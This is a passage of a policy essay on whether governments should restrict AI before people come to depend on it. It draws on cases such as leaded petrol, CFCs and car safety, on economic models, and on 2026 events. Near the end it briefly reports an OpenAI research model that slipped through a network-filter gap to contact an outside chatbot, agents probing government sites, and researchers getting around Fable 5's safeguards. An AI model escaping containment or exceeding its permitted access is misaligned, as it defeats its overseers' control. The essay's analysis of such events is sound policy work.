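Other governments are having similar trouble. In December 2026, two of Canada's largest operators would not commit to the government's original deadline for removing Huawei equipment (Legree, 2026, *Bell, Telus unclear on timeline for removing Huawei equipment*). The European Union is also considering a removal. GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile operators' trade group, estimates that it could cost up to $46 billion, about three times the official figure (Huang, 2026, *EU push to remove Huawei, ZTE gear will cost 3 times official*). The operators have an interest in a high estimate, but American carriers' approved costs were more than two and a half times what Congress had first set aside.

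Under the American programme, equipment that the government considered dangerous stayed in place for years because nobody had paid to replace it. A country may tolerate a risk of spying for six years, but leaving an AI system running that long would be reckless if it could help someone make a biological weapon.

### Cars and the demand for safety

By the mid-1960s about four in five American households had a car, and many families lived in suburbs where they could not easily shop or get to work without one. Crashes killed about 50,000 people in 1966. Carmakers mostly blamed drivers, but crash researchers had shown in the 1950s that a car's design also mattered. A rigid steering column, for example, could crush a driver's chest in an otherwise survivable collision.

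Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, brought unsafe car design to public attention in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965). General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and its president had to apologise before a Senate committee in March 1966. That September President Johnson signed a law that let the federal government set safety standards for new cars. Both houses of Congress had passed it unanimously. From 1968, new cars had to have seat belts, steering columns that collapsed in a crash, and other protective features.

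Henry Ford II warned that his company might have to close if it could not meet the proposed safety standards, but in 1977 he conceded that cars would not have become as safe without a federal law. Charles Kahane, a government statistician, estimated in 2015 that safety technologies had saved more than 600,000 American lives between 1960 and 2012. Seat belts account for over half of these, though many people wore them only after states required it. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had cancelled out the benefit of the standards by taking more risks, but most later studies found that the standards saved lives.

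This history seriously weakens the claim that dependence makes technology harder to restrict. Americans depended heavily on cars, yet Congress regulated car design without any organised revolt by drivers. Dependence may even have helped, since a family that drives every day has more reason to care about steering columns than one that rarely drives. If people come to rely on AI for medical advice or to manage their money, they too may demand that it be safe. The Annenberg survey fits this idea, since almost two thirds of heavy AI users wanted the government to do more.

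The 1966 US auto safety law was politically possible partly because it let everyone keep driving. Existing cars stayed on the road, and new ones did the same job with better protection. People who depend on a service react very differently to a rule like this than to one that takes the service away.

Some invented figures show why. Safety equipment adds $100 a year to the cost of owning a car, and the reduction in risk is worth 1 cent a mile to the driver. Without a car, the driver would have to use taxis and buses, which would cost 20 cents a mile more.

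| Miles driven a year | Net effect of safety equipment | Extra cost of travel without a car |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | Loss of $50 | $1,000 |
| 15,000 | Gain of $50 | $3,000 |

The person who drives more gains from the equipment but would lose three times as much if the government took the car away. Greater dependence can therefore lead the same person to support the equipment rule and to oppose more fiercely a rule that takes the car away.

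To meet a US federal safety standard, carmakers built most 1974 models so that they would not start until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. Even a heavy bag of shopping on the passenger seat could stop the car from starting. Drivers were furious, and in October 1974 Congress prohibited the government from requiring such a system, though it kept the requirement to install seat belts. *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), by the legal scholars Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst, describes how pressure from Congress and the courts moved the federal safety agency away from ambitious standards and towards recalls of defective cars.

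Even rules that keep a technology available can take decades to put in place. The US government first proposed automatic crash protection around 1970, but did not require front airbags in all new cars until the 1998 model year. Carmakers fought the rule for much of that time, even though drivers wanted safer cars. The Reagan administration cancelled it, but the Supreme Court ruled against the cancellation.

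Car buyers also had a selfish reason to want the 1966 standards, because the equipment protected the people inside. Pedestrians got less protection, and the American safety agency still had no standard in force to protect their heads in collisions when it proposed one in 2024. A rule that improves a chatbot's medical advice is like the 1966 standards, since it most helps the heavy users who rely on that advice. The worst AI risks are more like the danger to pedestrians, because a model that helps a stranger make a weapon endangers everybody, whether or not they use AI. Users gain no more than anyone else from preventing that, and they lose more if prevention means withdrawing the model.

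### Making a service safer or taking it away

A restriction can make a product safer without taking it away only if people can separate the danger from the service. Refiners could take the lead out of petrol and still sell fuel that ran a car. Drug companies could replace the propellant in an inhaler and deliver the same medicine. The law removed an ingredient from each product, and most users kept what they valued.

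A restriction's effect on users can also depend on money. For someone in London, removing Huawei meant waiting longer for 5G. For a rural American customer whose only carrier could not afford new equipment, the same kind of rule could mean losing phone service. The FCC's loan changed the law's effect on these customers without changing what it prohibited. An uninsured asthma patient who could not afford a replacement inhaler was in a similar position.

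Some AI dangers can probably be removed without making the model less useful. A developer can add a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons, or fix a security flaw, and most users will never notice. Removing a danger is harder when the knowledge that makes a model dangerous also makes it useful. A biologist may want help with the same laboratory methods that a terrorist would need. A government might license her to keep the full model while everyone else gets a weaker one. If the model could escape human control, even licensed use might be too risky.

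| | When the harm was known | How entrenched it was | Who claimed hardship | Fallback | What the rule did | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol (US) | Warnings in 1925, strong evidence in the 1970s | In nearly all petrol | Small refiners, additive makers | Unleaded petrol | Phased out lead and kept petrol on sale | 1974 to 1996 |
| CFCs | Warning in 1974, ozone hole reported in 1985 | In fridges, foam and inhalers | Producers, industrial users, asthma patients | Other gases, dearer inhalers | Phased out the gases, inhalers last | 1987 to 1996 for most uses in rich countries, 2008 for US albuterol inhalers |
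| Huawei equipment | Feared misuse, warnings by 2012 | 35% of UK mobile access in 2019, some rural US networks | Phone operators, rural carriers | Rival suppliers, at high cost | Ordered removal | UK: 2020 to 2027, US: since 2020 and unfinished |
| Unsafe car design (US) | Crash research in the 1950s | Four in five households had a car | Carmakers | The same cars with better protection | Set standards for new cars | Law in 1966, first standards for all new cars in 1968 |

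These cases only partly support the idea that acting early is easier. Leaded petrol was much less entrenched in 1925 than in 1974, yet the government failed to restrict it the first time. By 1982 some large refiners had invested in removing lead and wanted the rules to stay. DuPont also became more supportive of limits on CFCs as it saw a market for substitutes. The quality of the substitutes and who stood to profit from them seem to have mattered at least as much as how many people relied on the old product.

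### How far the older cases apply to AI

Four cases are too few to measure how much dependence delays a rule. Studying only technologies that governments managed to restrict also makes success look more common than it was. Asbestos is one case where a restriction mostly failed at first. The EPA banned most asbestos products in 1989, decades after doctors learned that the fibres caused cancer. A federal court overturned most of the ban two years later, partly because the agency had not properly considered less burdensome options and the risks of substitutes. The EPA did not ban chrysotile, the last type still imported into the United States, until 2024, and it gave some factories years to stop using it.

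AI has also spread much faster. The lead phase-down followed a slow cycle, as families replaced their cars every several years. ChatGPT reached more than a billion weekly users within four years. The speed of software updates could help a regulator, because developers can move millions of people to a safer model in a day. But this works only if a safer model exists, and people may come to depend on AI before anyone has built one.

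Bans are harder to enforce on technology that can be easily copied. Inspectors can check whether a phone mast still has Huawei equipment on it, and that equipment can't be copied like software. Even with physical goods, enforcement can fail. Smugglers brought large amounts of CFCs into the United States in the 1990s, when old car air conditioners still needed them. Published model weights are far easier to smuggle, so a ban might take a model away from hospitals and law-abiding firms but leave it with the people the government fears most.

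Lead had one main use in petrol, and CFCs had perhaps a dozen important ones. Regulators could examine each use, look for a substitute and set a date for ending it. A general-purpose AI model has thousands of uses, some unknown to its developer. An accountant might find a fallback within a week, while a blind lawyer might wait years for one. A single deadline for everyone would let the accountant's use continue longer than necessary and end the lawyer's before a substitute was available.

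## When a safety rule must come before dependence

A government considering restrictions on AI has much the same choice as the American government had over leaded petrol in 1925. It can act on weak evidence while restrictions are easier to impose, or wait for better evidence until they are harder to impose.

### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis goes wrong when one option is irreversible and better information is on its way. Suppose a government can dam a valley now or decide next year. The dam is worth 10. The wild valley is worth 16 if a survey finds a rare species there and nothing if it doesn't, and the chances are even. On average the wild valley is worth 8, so building looks right. But a government that waits for the survey can keep the valley if the species is there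 and build if it isn't, losing only 1 from the year's delay. Waiting is then worth

0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 9 = 12.5

The extra 2.5 is the value of keeping the choice open. It doesn't depend on any dislike of risk.

If people can't easily give up AI once they have adopted it, widespread adoption is like the dam, and the argument favours holding back until more is known. But rules can also be hard to undo. The economist Robert Pindyck pointed out in 2000 that environmental policy involves two kinds of irreversibility. Pollution may do permanent damage, which favours acting early, but firms can't recover the money they spend on complying, which favours waiting.

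An early AI rule can also become permanent for political reasons, because the people who gain from it will defend it and hardly anyone will campaign for benefits they have never had. If a rule kept a useful medical model off the market, patients might never learn that the model would have helped them.

### An early limit against a late one

Suppose an early limit on an AI system would cost society 15, mostly in lost benefits, and would prevent all harm. There is a 30% chance that the system is dangerous, in which case it will do harm of 100 unless someone restricts it. A government that waits will learn the truth before the harm happens. By then people depend on the system, so restricting it costs 40, and the restriction passes only with probability q. If the system turns out to be safe, waiting has cost nothing. The expected cost of waiting is therefore

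0.3 × (40q + 100(1 − q))

| | Cost of a later restriction | Chance that it passes | Expected cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No entrenchment | 15 | 100% | 4.5 |
| Costlier later | 40 | 100% | 12 |
| Harder to pass later | 15 | 50% | 17.25 |
| Costlier and harder to pass later | 40 | 50% | 21 |

The early limit costs 15 in every row, so waiting is better in the first two rows and worse in the last two. With a later cost of 40, the two choices are equal when q is about 0.83, so a government that is 90% sure it could restrict the system later should wait, while one that is only 70% sure should act now.

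Political resistance alone can make acting early the better choice, even if the cost of the restriction does not rise. If the later restriction still cost 15, acting early would be better once q fell below about 0.59. If the later restriction were certain to pass, its cost would have to rise above 50 before acting early was better.

These numbers are invented, and the example favors the early limit by assuming it prevents all the harm. A rule written early, with the poor knowledge Collingridge described, may miss much of the danger. If the limit prevented only 70% of the harm, the loss from acting early would be 15 + 0.3 × 30 = 24, which is worse than waiting even with q at 0.5.

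The example is also unfavourable to the early limit because it assumes the limit is permanent. Suppose 5 of the limit's cost of 15 falls in the first few years and the other 10 afterwards. If the government could be relied on to lift the limit once the system proved safe, the expected cost would drop to 5 + 0.3 × 10 = 8. The early limit would then be better than even a later restriction that was certain to pass. So the chance of repealing a mistaken rule matters as well as the chance of passing a late one.

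The example also assumes that evidence of danger comes before the harm. If the first evidence is the catastrophe, the expected loss from waiting is 0.3 × 100 = 30, however willing the legislature is to act afterwards.

### Does knowledge of harm come from time or from use?

Economists who have modelled AI adoption disagree about where the evidence would come from. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, describe an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If so, some of the sectors that switched can't go back, and the damage they do grows with the technology's capabilities. Each year that passes without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. A sector should switch when

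gain this year > μ × λ × η × L

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming at all, and λ is the yearly rate at which it would then arrive. η is the chance that the sector could not switch back, and L is its total future loss in that case.

In their illustration, μ starts at 20%, λ is 5% and η is one half. The damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by either 2.6% or 3.8%. Solving their rule with these numbers gives the following path.

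| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is coming | Sectors that should have switched (2.6% a year) | Sectors that should have switched (3.8% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |

After the first couple of decades, the technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. A more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong, and when the gains will keep growing for many decades, a delay of a few years sacrifices little by comparison. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, the technology that improves faster should spread faster. Acemoglu and Lensman stress that the true values are very uncertain, so the table should not be read as a schedule for AI. But ChatGPT has spread far faster than either path.

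In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, unregulated firms adopt a new technology too early because they ignore part of the damage they do to others. The wrong sectors may also adopt it first. For example, AI-made disinformation could be profitable for a social media company but disastrous for democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low enough, while letting other sectors use it. This is closer to banning AI in certain settings than to capping AI in general.

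The use of ChatGPT in secondary schools has been cited as an example of AI adoption that may be impossible to reverse. The Los Angeles moratorium suggests that at least part of that adoption was easier to reverse than feared.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replies that a government learns nothing by waiting if harm shows up only in use. In a simple example of his two-period model, AI brings benefits of 10 a year, with a 30% chance that it also does damage of 35 a year, for a net loss of 25. A year of full adoption is worth 10 − 0.3 × 35 = −0.5 on average, so a government that looked only at that year would reject it. But full adoption reveals whether the damage is real. If it isn't, society gains 10 in the second year, and if it is, society stops using AI. The two years together are worth −0.5 + 0.7 × 10 = 6.5 on average.

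If society can't stop, it has a 30% chance of losing another 25 in the second year, and the total falls to −1. Adopting in half the economy limits that loss but also halves the chance of detecting the damage.

| Plan | Value if society can undo adoption | Value if it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt everywhere and learn from use | 6.5 | −1 |
| Adopt in half the economy and learn from use | 3 | 1.125 |
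| Wait a year for tests that always detect the damage | 7 | 7 |
| Wait a year for tests that detect it half the time | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 |

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about harms over time, regardless of how many sectors have adopted the technology, while Gans assumes that it learns about them only through adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, but they concede in their conclusion that early adoption might help society learn. Gans accepts that testing before release works well for drugs and buildings. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his argument, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use.

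Each assumption suits some harms better than others. A developer can test before release whether a model gives useful help with a biological weapon, but no laboratory test could have shown how months of working with AI might affect the Polish endoscopists' skill. Some of the harms that tests can find are among the worst, and it would be reckless to learn about those from use. However, Barnett warns that benchmarks often miss important capabilities, so the table's fourth row may be more realistic than its third.

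Neither model includes voters. In Gans's model, the government stops using AI as soon as it learns of the harm, provided that stopping is technically possible. But the same use that reveals the harm also lets skills fade and gives people a reason to defend the system. By the time society has learned enough to stop, it may have moved from the table's left-hand column to the right-hand one.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for both kinds of learning. They recommend an "adaptive speed limit", in which the regulator caps how far a technology may scale up in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence comes in. For example, a regulator might let a new AI agent serve a million people in its first three months and five million in the next three, then hold it there if problems appeared.

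They prove that this policy gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the firm is learning or how much of the harm to society the firm will take into account. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator. If it chooses to go slower than the cap, it does so to make sure it can still change course if bad news arrives, and that caution benefits society too. Under their assumptions, the policy is also the only one with this guarantee that the regulator would never have a reason to abandon later.

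In the model, every expansion is irreversible, so the cap can stop growth but never takes anything away. The cap should therefore be easier to keep in place than a withdrawal, although Koh and Sanguanmoo don't model elections or lobbying.

### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

Barnett lists societal dependence as one of fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He sorts them into four groups and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

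| Group | What could go wrong | Barnett's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Governments lose track of AI chips, old or new | Difficult |
| | Someone defeats the monitoring of chips | Reversible |
| Limits on training | Algorithms improve, or a new approach needs far less computing power | Almost impossible |
| | Developers train across many small sites, or limits on research fail | Difficult |
| Dangerous models | Developers build or release a catastrophically dangerous model, or release one that can run without human help | Almost impossible |
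| Politics | Society comes to depend on AI, or power shifts between states | Difficult |
| | AI companies gain influence, states refuse inspections, or nobody enforces the rules | Reversible |

The ratings are Barnett's own judgments, and he gives little evidence for most of them, but the reasoning behind the worst ones is easy to follow. He cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a model needs 100,000 chips to train today, developers could train an equally capable one on about 1,200 chips in four years at the slowest rate, or on fewer than 30 in two years at the fastest. A government can't make researchers forget a better method. Dependence is easier to reverse, because people can retrain and firms can rebuild their fallbacks, though doing so costs money.

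In the worked example, q should therefore be the chance that a later restriction both passes and works. Dependence makes it less likely to pass, and better algorithms make it less likely to work. Barnett's case for haste rests more on better algorithms, and would hold even if voters were quite willing to give up their AI tools. He also thinks that dependence and AI companies' influence would each make the other a bigger political obstacle, which fits Callander's account of an industry that gains political power as it grows.

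Barnett sees no prospect of a clear warning before governments pass a point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can tell before a model is trained what it will be able to do, so a government might realise only afterwards that it had acted too late. He advises governments to act now to keep a later restriction possible. Governments would track existing chips and require new ones to report their location, keep chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections, pay for better monitoring technology, and make developers report their models' capabilities and any incidents. The United States and China would begin sharing information about their data centres.

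None of this would take a tool away from anyone, so users probably wouldn't resist it much. Barnett says the costs would be fairly small but doesn't estimate them. He also wants governments to steer small buyers away from owning AI chips and towards renting them in the cloud. Small firms would then rely even more on a few large suppliers.

Advice to act without a clear signal also needs a limit, because the same reasoning could justify almost any precaution. In the worked example, the limit is a 15% probability of danger. Below that, the expected loss from waiting is less than 15, even if a later restriction has no chance of passing. A government that acts without a clear signal still has to believe the danger is reasonably likely, or choose measures that impose so little burden that the probability hardly matters.

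### The case for resilience

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor don't think anyone can supply the probability of an AI catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they point out that insurers can price the risk of car accidents because they have records of many similar accidents. AI catastrophes have no such record, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

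They instead recommend resilience, meaning preparation that makes a shock less likely to cause harm and limits the harm it does cause. Their newer essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), lists measures governments could take, such as improving the screening of orders for synthetic biology, tracking access to dangerous materials, paying experts who find security flaws, and using AI to test the defences of hospitals, schools and power grids. These measures help whether or not an attacker uses AI.

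Good defences could change the result of the worked example. Suppose spending 2 on them cut the harm from 100 to 40. The loss from waiting would then be 2 + 0.3 × 40 = 14, whether or not the later restriction passed, which is less than the loss of 15 from the early limit.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect early restrictions to achieve less than their supporters hope. Rivals can match the most capable models within months, and openly published models follow soon after, so withholding a capability delays its spread by a few months at most. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to restrict published models, then access to commercial ones, and perhaps where researchers may work. In the 1990s the United States treated encryption software as an arms export and investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions, and encryption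 became the basis of online banking.

They concede that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run, that many hospitals and schools are poorly defended, and that the federal government is bad at the sustained, varied work that resilience requires. If defences take years to build and the dangerous model arrives in months, the few extra months that a restriction provides could be worth having.

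Barnett would agree with part of Narayanan and Kapoor's list, since both sides want developers to disclose more about their models and want legal protection for whistleblowers. They disagree most directly over published weights. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour open models because wide access helps defenders and prevents a few companies from controlling AI. They also advise governments to be ready to change course if AI doesn't develop as the two researchers expect. But if policymakers stopped promoting open models, the most dangerous one already published would still be in circulation.

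### The suspension of Fable 5

Narayanan and Kapoor say three features make a government intervention extraordinary: it acts on harms that haven't happened, burdens people who wouldn't cause them, and bypasses the normal rulemaking process. A month after their essay appeared, the US government intervened in a way that had all three features.

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a very capable model with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations that defend software. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order was a letter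 to one company, and the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it an unprecedented use of export controls.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That figure describes how many people the model reached, but few of them can have depended on it after three days. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the company's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout. Most customers could go back to what they had been using the week before, so D should have been close to zero.

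This restriction did not last, which counts against the idea that early restrictions last because nobody depends on what they remove. The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after switching it off.

One reason the controls were lifted is that the danger came to look smaller. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), much weaker models could find the same software flaws and produce the same demonstration of an attack. The company also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. Anthropic had an obvious interest in these findings, though it says government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely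 strong. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, the official reason for lifting the controls was a new evaluation of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, work with officials on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department kept the power to bring the controls back.

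The order was also weak from the start. Other agencies had not reviewed it, though an official told Congress that no such review was required, according to S&P Global (2026). One department had imposed it by letter and could withdraw it the same way, without a vote. Some observers saw it as a continuation of the administration's dispute with Anthropic, which had already led to the Pentagon's ban.

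The company had a strong financial reason to settle because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that investors would worry that the government could switch off its models at will. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the company's executives spent much of June making their case to officials in Washington, but adds that nobody outside knows how much competitive pressure influenced the decision. In Bove's account, the company bargains with officials and users play no part.

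The suspension therefore shows that a restriction can end quickly even when people don't yet depend on what it restricts. It failed if its purpose was to keep the models away from foreigners, but if its purpose was to get a flaw fixed, it worked about as well as Italy's four-week block on ChatGPT. We can't tell from this case how much harder the same order would have been to keep in place after two years of use. The case suggests that a government that acts early also needs public evidence and a settled legal process. Anthropic itself said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a law with clear and fair procedures.

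The government intervened even earlier with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, before the public had access. In the same month, the company limited the model to vetted partners at the government's request and delayed the public launch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, complained mildly that the process wasn't ideal. Ordinary users didn't lose access to anything they had already been using.

### Conditions that favour acting first

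Acting first makes most sense when the harm would be severe and impossible to undo. If the harm in the worked example were 1,000 instead of 100, waiting would be the better choice only if the government were about 99% sure it could restrict the system later. For a harm that people can repair, such as errors in a clinic's notes, a better rule may be worth a few years' delay.

The case for an early rule is also stronger when people adopt AI faster than researchers can learn about its effects. Two years after Italy blocked ChatGPT, economists were still publishing conflicting results about the block's effects, and hundreds of millions more people had started using AI. In such cases a government gains little by waiting, unless it uses the time to fund research.

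A late restriction does more harm and is harder to pass when the fallbacks are poor. If accountants can return to last year's software within a week, a government can wait. It has less time if hospitals are about to stop training interpreters because they use AI translation, since withdrawing the AI later would leave some patients unable to talk to their doctors. Fallbacks can also improve, as the substitutes for CFCs did, and then waiting makes the restriction easier.

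Finally, the early rule must have a low cost. If it cost 25 instead of 15 in the worked example, acting early would be better only if a later restriction had less than about a 28% chance of passing. Requiring developers to test a model and report the results costs far less than forbidding them to train it, and is easier for a government to reverse if the danger turns out not to exist.

AI scribes clearly meet only one of these conditions. Hospitals are adopting them fast, but doctors still have a good fallback, and staff can correct most mistakes. The case for acting first is much stronger for a model that might help someone design a pathogen, because one release could do permanent harm. Even then, some rules would sacrifice more than others. Testing the model before release might delay it by a few weeks, while a ban on training it would prevent any medical discoveries it might have led to.

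## Restricting new systems while keeping existing ones

Users have the least reason to resist a restriction when it covers something they don't use yet. The American car standards of 1966 applied only to new cars, and the treaty on CFCs let families keep their fridges. Governments could similarly stop developers from training more capable models, make them leave a dangerous capability out of an otherwise useful model, or write shutdown powers into law before anyone has much reason to oppose them.

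### A limit on training

The ban on large training runs that Barnett describes would still let developers train small models and models for narrow, safe purposes, and everyone could keep using existing models. D, the measure of dependence, would be zero for the banned models, because nobody has used them.

A limit on training is also easier to enforce than a limit on use. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 AI chips to train, but a copy of it can run on a few. Inspectors would find one large data centre training a model much more easily than thousands of small installations running copies of it.

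Barnett points out that developers could still make existing models more capable under the ban by letting them work longer on each problem, and that this use might then need monitoring too. He also thinks governments would have to restrict some AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months.

The closest real example is a pause OpenAI imposed on itself in 2026. On 20 September, one of its research models, which was supposed to be offline, found a gap in a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a question, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them, and running them with tools. The pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

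ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for outside developers worked as usual during the pause in training, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company resumed internal use of its most advanced models as well as training, so some employees had presumably gone without those models. A developer whose researchers rely on unreleased models can't easily stop work on new systems without taking tools away from its own staff.

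OpenAI had already paused reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks that summer. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company admits that tighter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, new monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered, and OpenAI said it would not charge customers for this. The company bore the direct cost, and customers may at most have waited longer for new models.

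OpenAI could end either pause whenever it liked, so neither was a restriction in the strict sense. A pause of less than two weeks is also weak evidence of how people would respond to an indefinite ban. But Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expects to pause again. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. A government could require this by law without taking a tool away from any customer.

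### People who counted on better models

D leaves out people who expected to gain from models that don't exist yet. On 18 September 2026, two days before OpenAI's model went online, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies behind them. The heads of the four AI developers had publicly agreed that progress should slow down. The plaintiffs argue that this was an illegal agreement between competitors and makes their subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They want to represent every paying subscriber in the country.

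Four plaintiffs are too few to show how many subscribers feel deprived. They also say they don't object to the companies asking the government for AI rules, and their lead lawyer warned that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements controlled its safety. Still, their claim is consistent with the theory that people judge losses against what they expected to have, which the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (2006). If they are right, a subscriber who expects a better model every few months may experience a halt as a loss, though probably a milder one than losing the current model.

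Investors stand to lose much more. Suppose a data centre costs €6 billion and earns €1 billion in its first year, and its owners expect earnings to grow by 20% a year as models improve. Over five years they would earn about €7.4 billion, a profit of €1.4 billion. If a limit on training kept earnings flat, they would earn €5 billion, a loss of €1 billion, even though every existing customer kept the same service. Electricians who expected to build the next data centre would lose work too. Barnett adds that AI companies may promise benefits from future systems, which could lead the public to defend breakthroughs that haven't happened.

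A limit on training can also fail for reasons unrelated to users. Condon reports that in late September President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, saying the United States was well ahead of China and would not be "putting on brakes". By then he had agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers.

### Removing one capability

A developer can sometimes remove a dangerous capability without changing the rest of the model. The Chinese company Moonshot left cyberattack material out of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

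The previous model had scored 33%. Without the filtering, the new one would have gained 57.5 points, and the filtering reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Kimi K3.1 Pro is therefore still much better at hacking than its predecessor, probably because hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot had good reason to keep. The filtering took very little away from users or, it seems, from attackers.

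Filtering may work better where the danger lies in specialised knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data of small language models. The filtering did not harm the models' other abilities, and even 10,000 steps of further training on such text did not teach them the subject. But they could still use the dangerous information if it was in the prompt. Resistance to further training matters most for models whose weights are public, as Kimi K3.1 Pro's have been since November, because anyone who downloads one can train it further.

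Anthropic chose another method for Fable 5, which passes some risky requests to a weaker model. The knowledge stays in the model, and a filter controls who can use it. A user whose harmless request is flagged by mistake gets a poorer answer instead of a refusal. Even a good filter can make many of these mistakes. Suppose users send 10 million harmless coding requests a day and attackers send 1,000. A filter that catches 99% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless requests will catch 990 attacks and flag about 100,000 harmless requests.

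A capability limit mainly burdens people whose legitimate work resembles an attack, such as the only security specialist at a small hospital. A small hospital is less likely than a bank to have access to the less filtered Mythos 5. The limit can therefore raise a valid complaint about fairness, which a government could mostly settle by licensing more of the people who need full access.

The timing of a restriction also matters. OpenAI found that its Astra model could discover unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, and *Path to Astra* describes stronger safeguards for the model's release. Users who have these safeguards from the first day don't lose anything they already had. By contrast, the stricter filter that Anthropic added to Fable 5 after the model's suspension affected people who had already used it without that filter.

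### Shutdown powers passed in advance

A legislature can also decide today what would justify switching off a system later. California nearly did so in 2024 with SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. Before training one of the largest models, a developer would have had to build in the ability to perform a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy under the developer's control. The developer would also have had to write down the conditions under which it would use the shutdown.

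The bill required developers to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. This was sensible, since switching off a model that helps run a power grid could kill people. But it also made dependence a legal reason to hesitate before shutting a model down. A developer's case for leaving a model on would grow stronger as more hospitals and utilities adopted it, and the bill had no rule for weighing a blackout against the danger from the model.

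Under the European Union's AI Act, a national regulator can order a company to fix, withdraw or recall a system that endangers health, safety or fundamental rights and breaks the Act's rules. A withdrawal stops anyone new from getting the system, while a recall takes it back from organisations that already have it or disables it for them. A regulator could start with a withdrawal, which existing users would hardly notice, and save a recall for serious danger. The European Commission can make similar demands about general-purpose models.

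A company normally has at most 15 working days to comply with such an order, but the Pentagon took about seven months to replace Claude. A hospital with three weeks' notice of a recall would need a fallback already in place, and a law passed in advance at least gives it a reason to prepare one.

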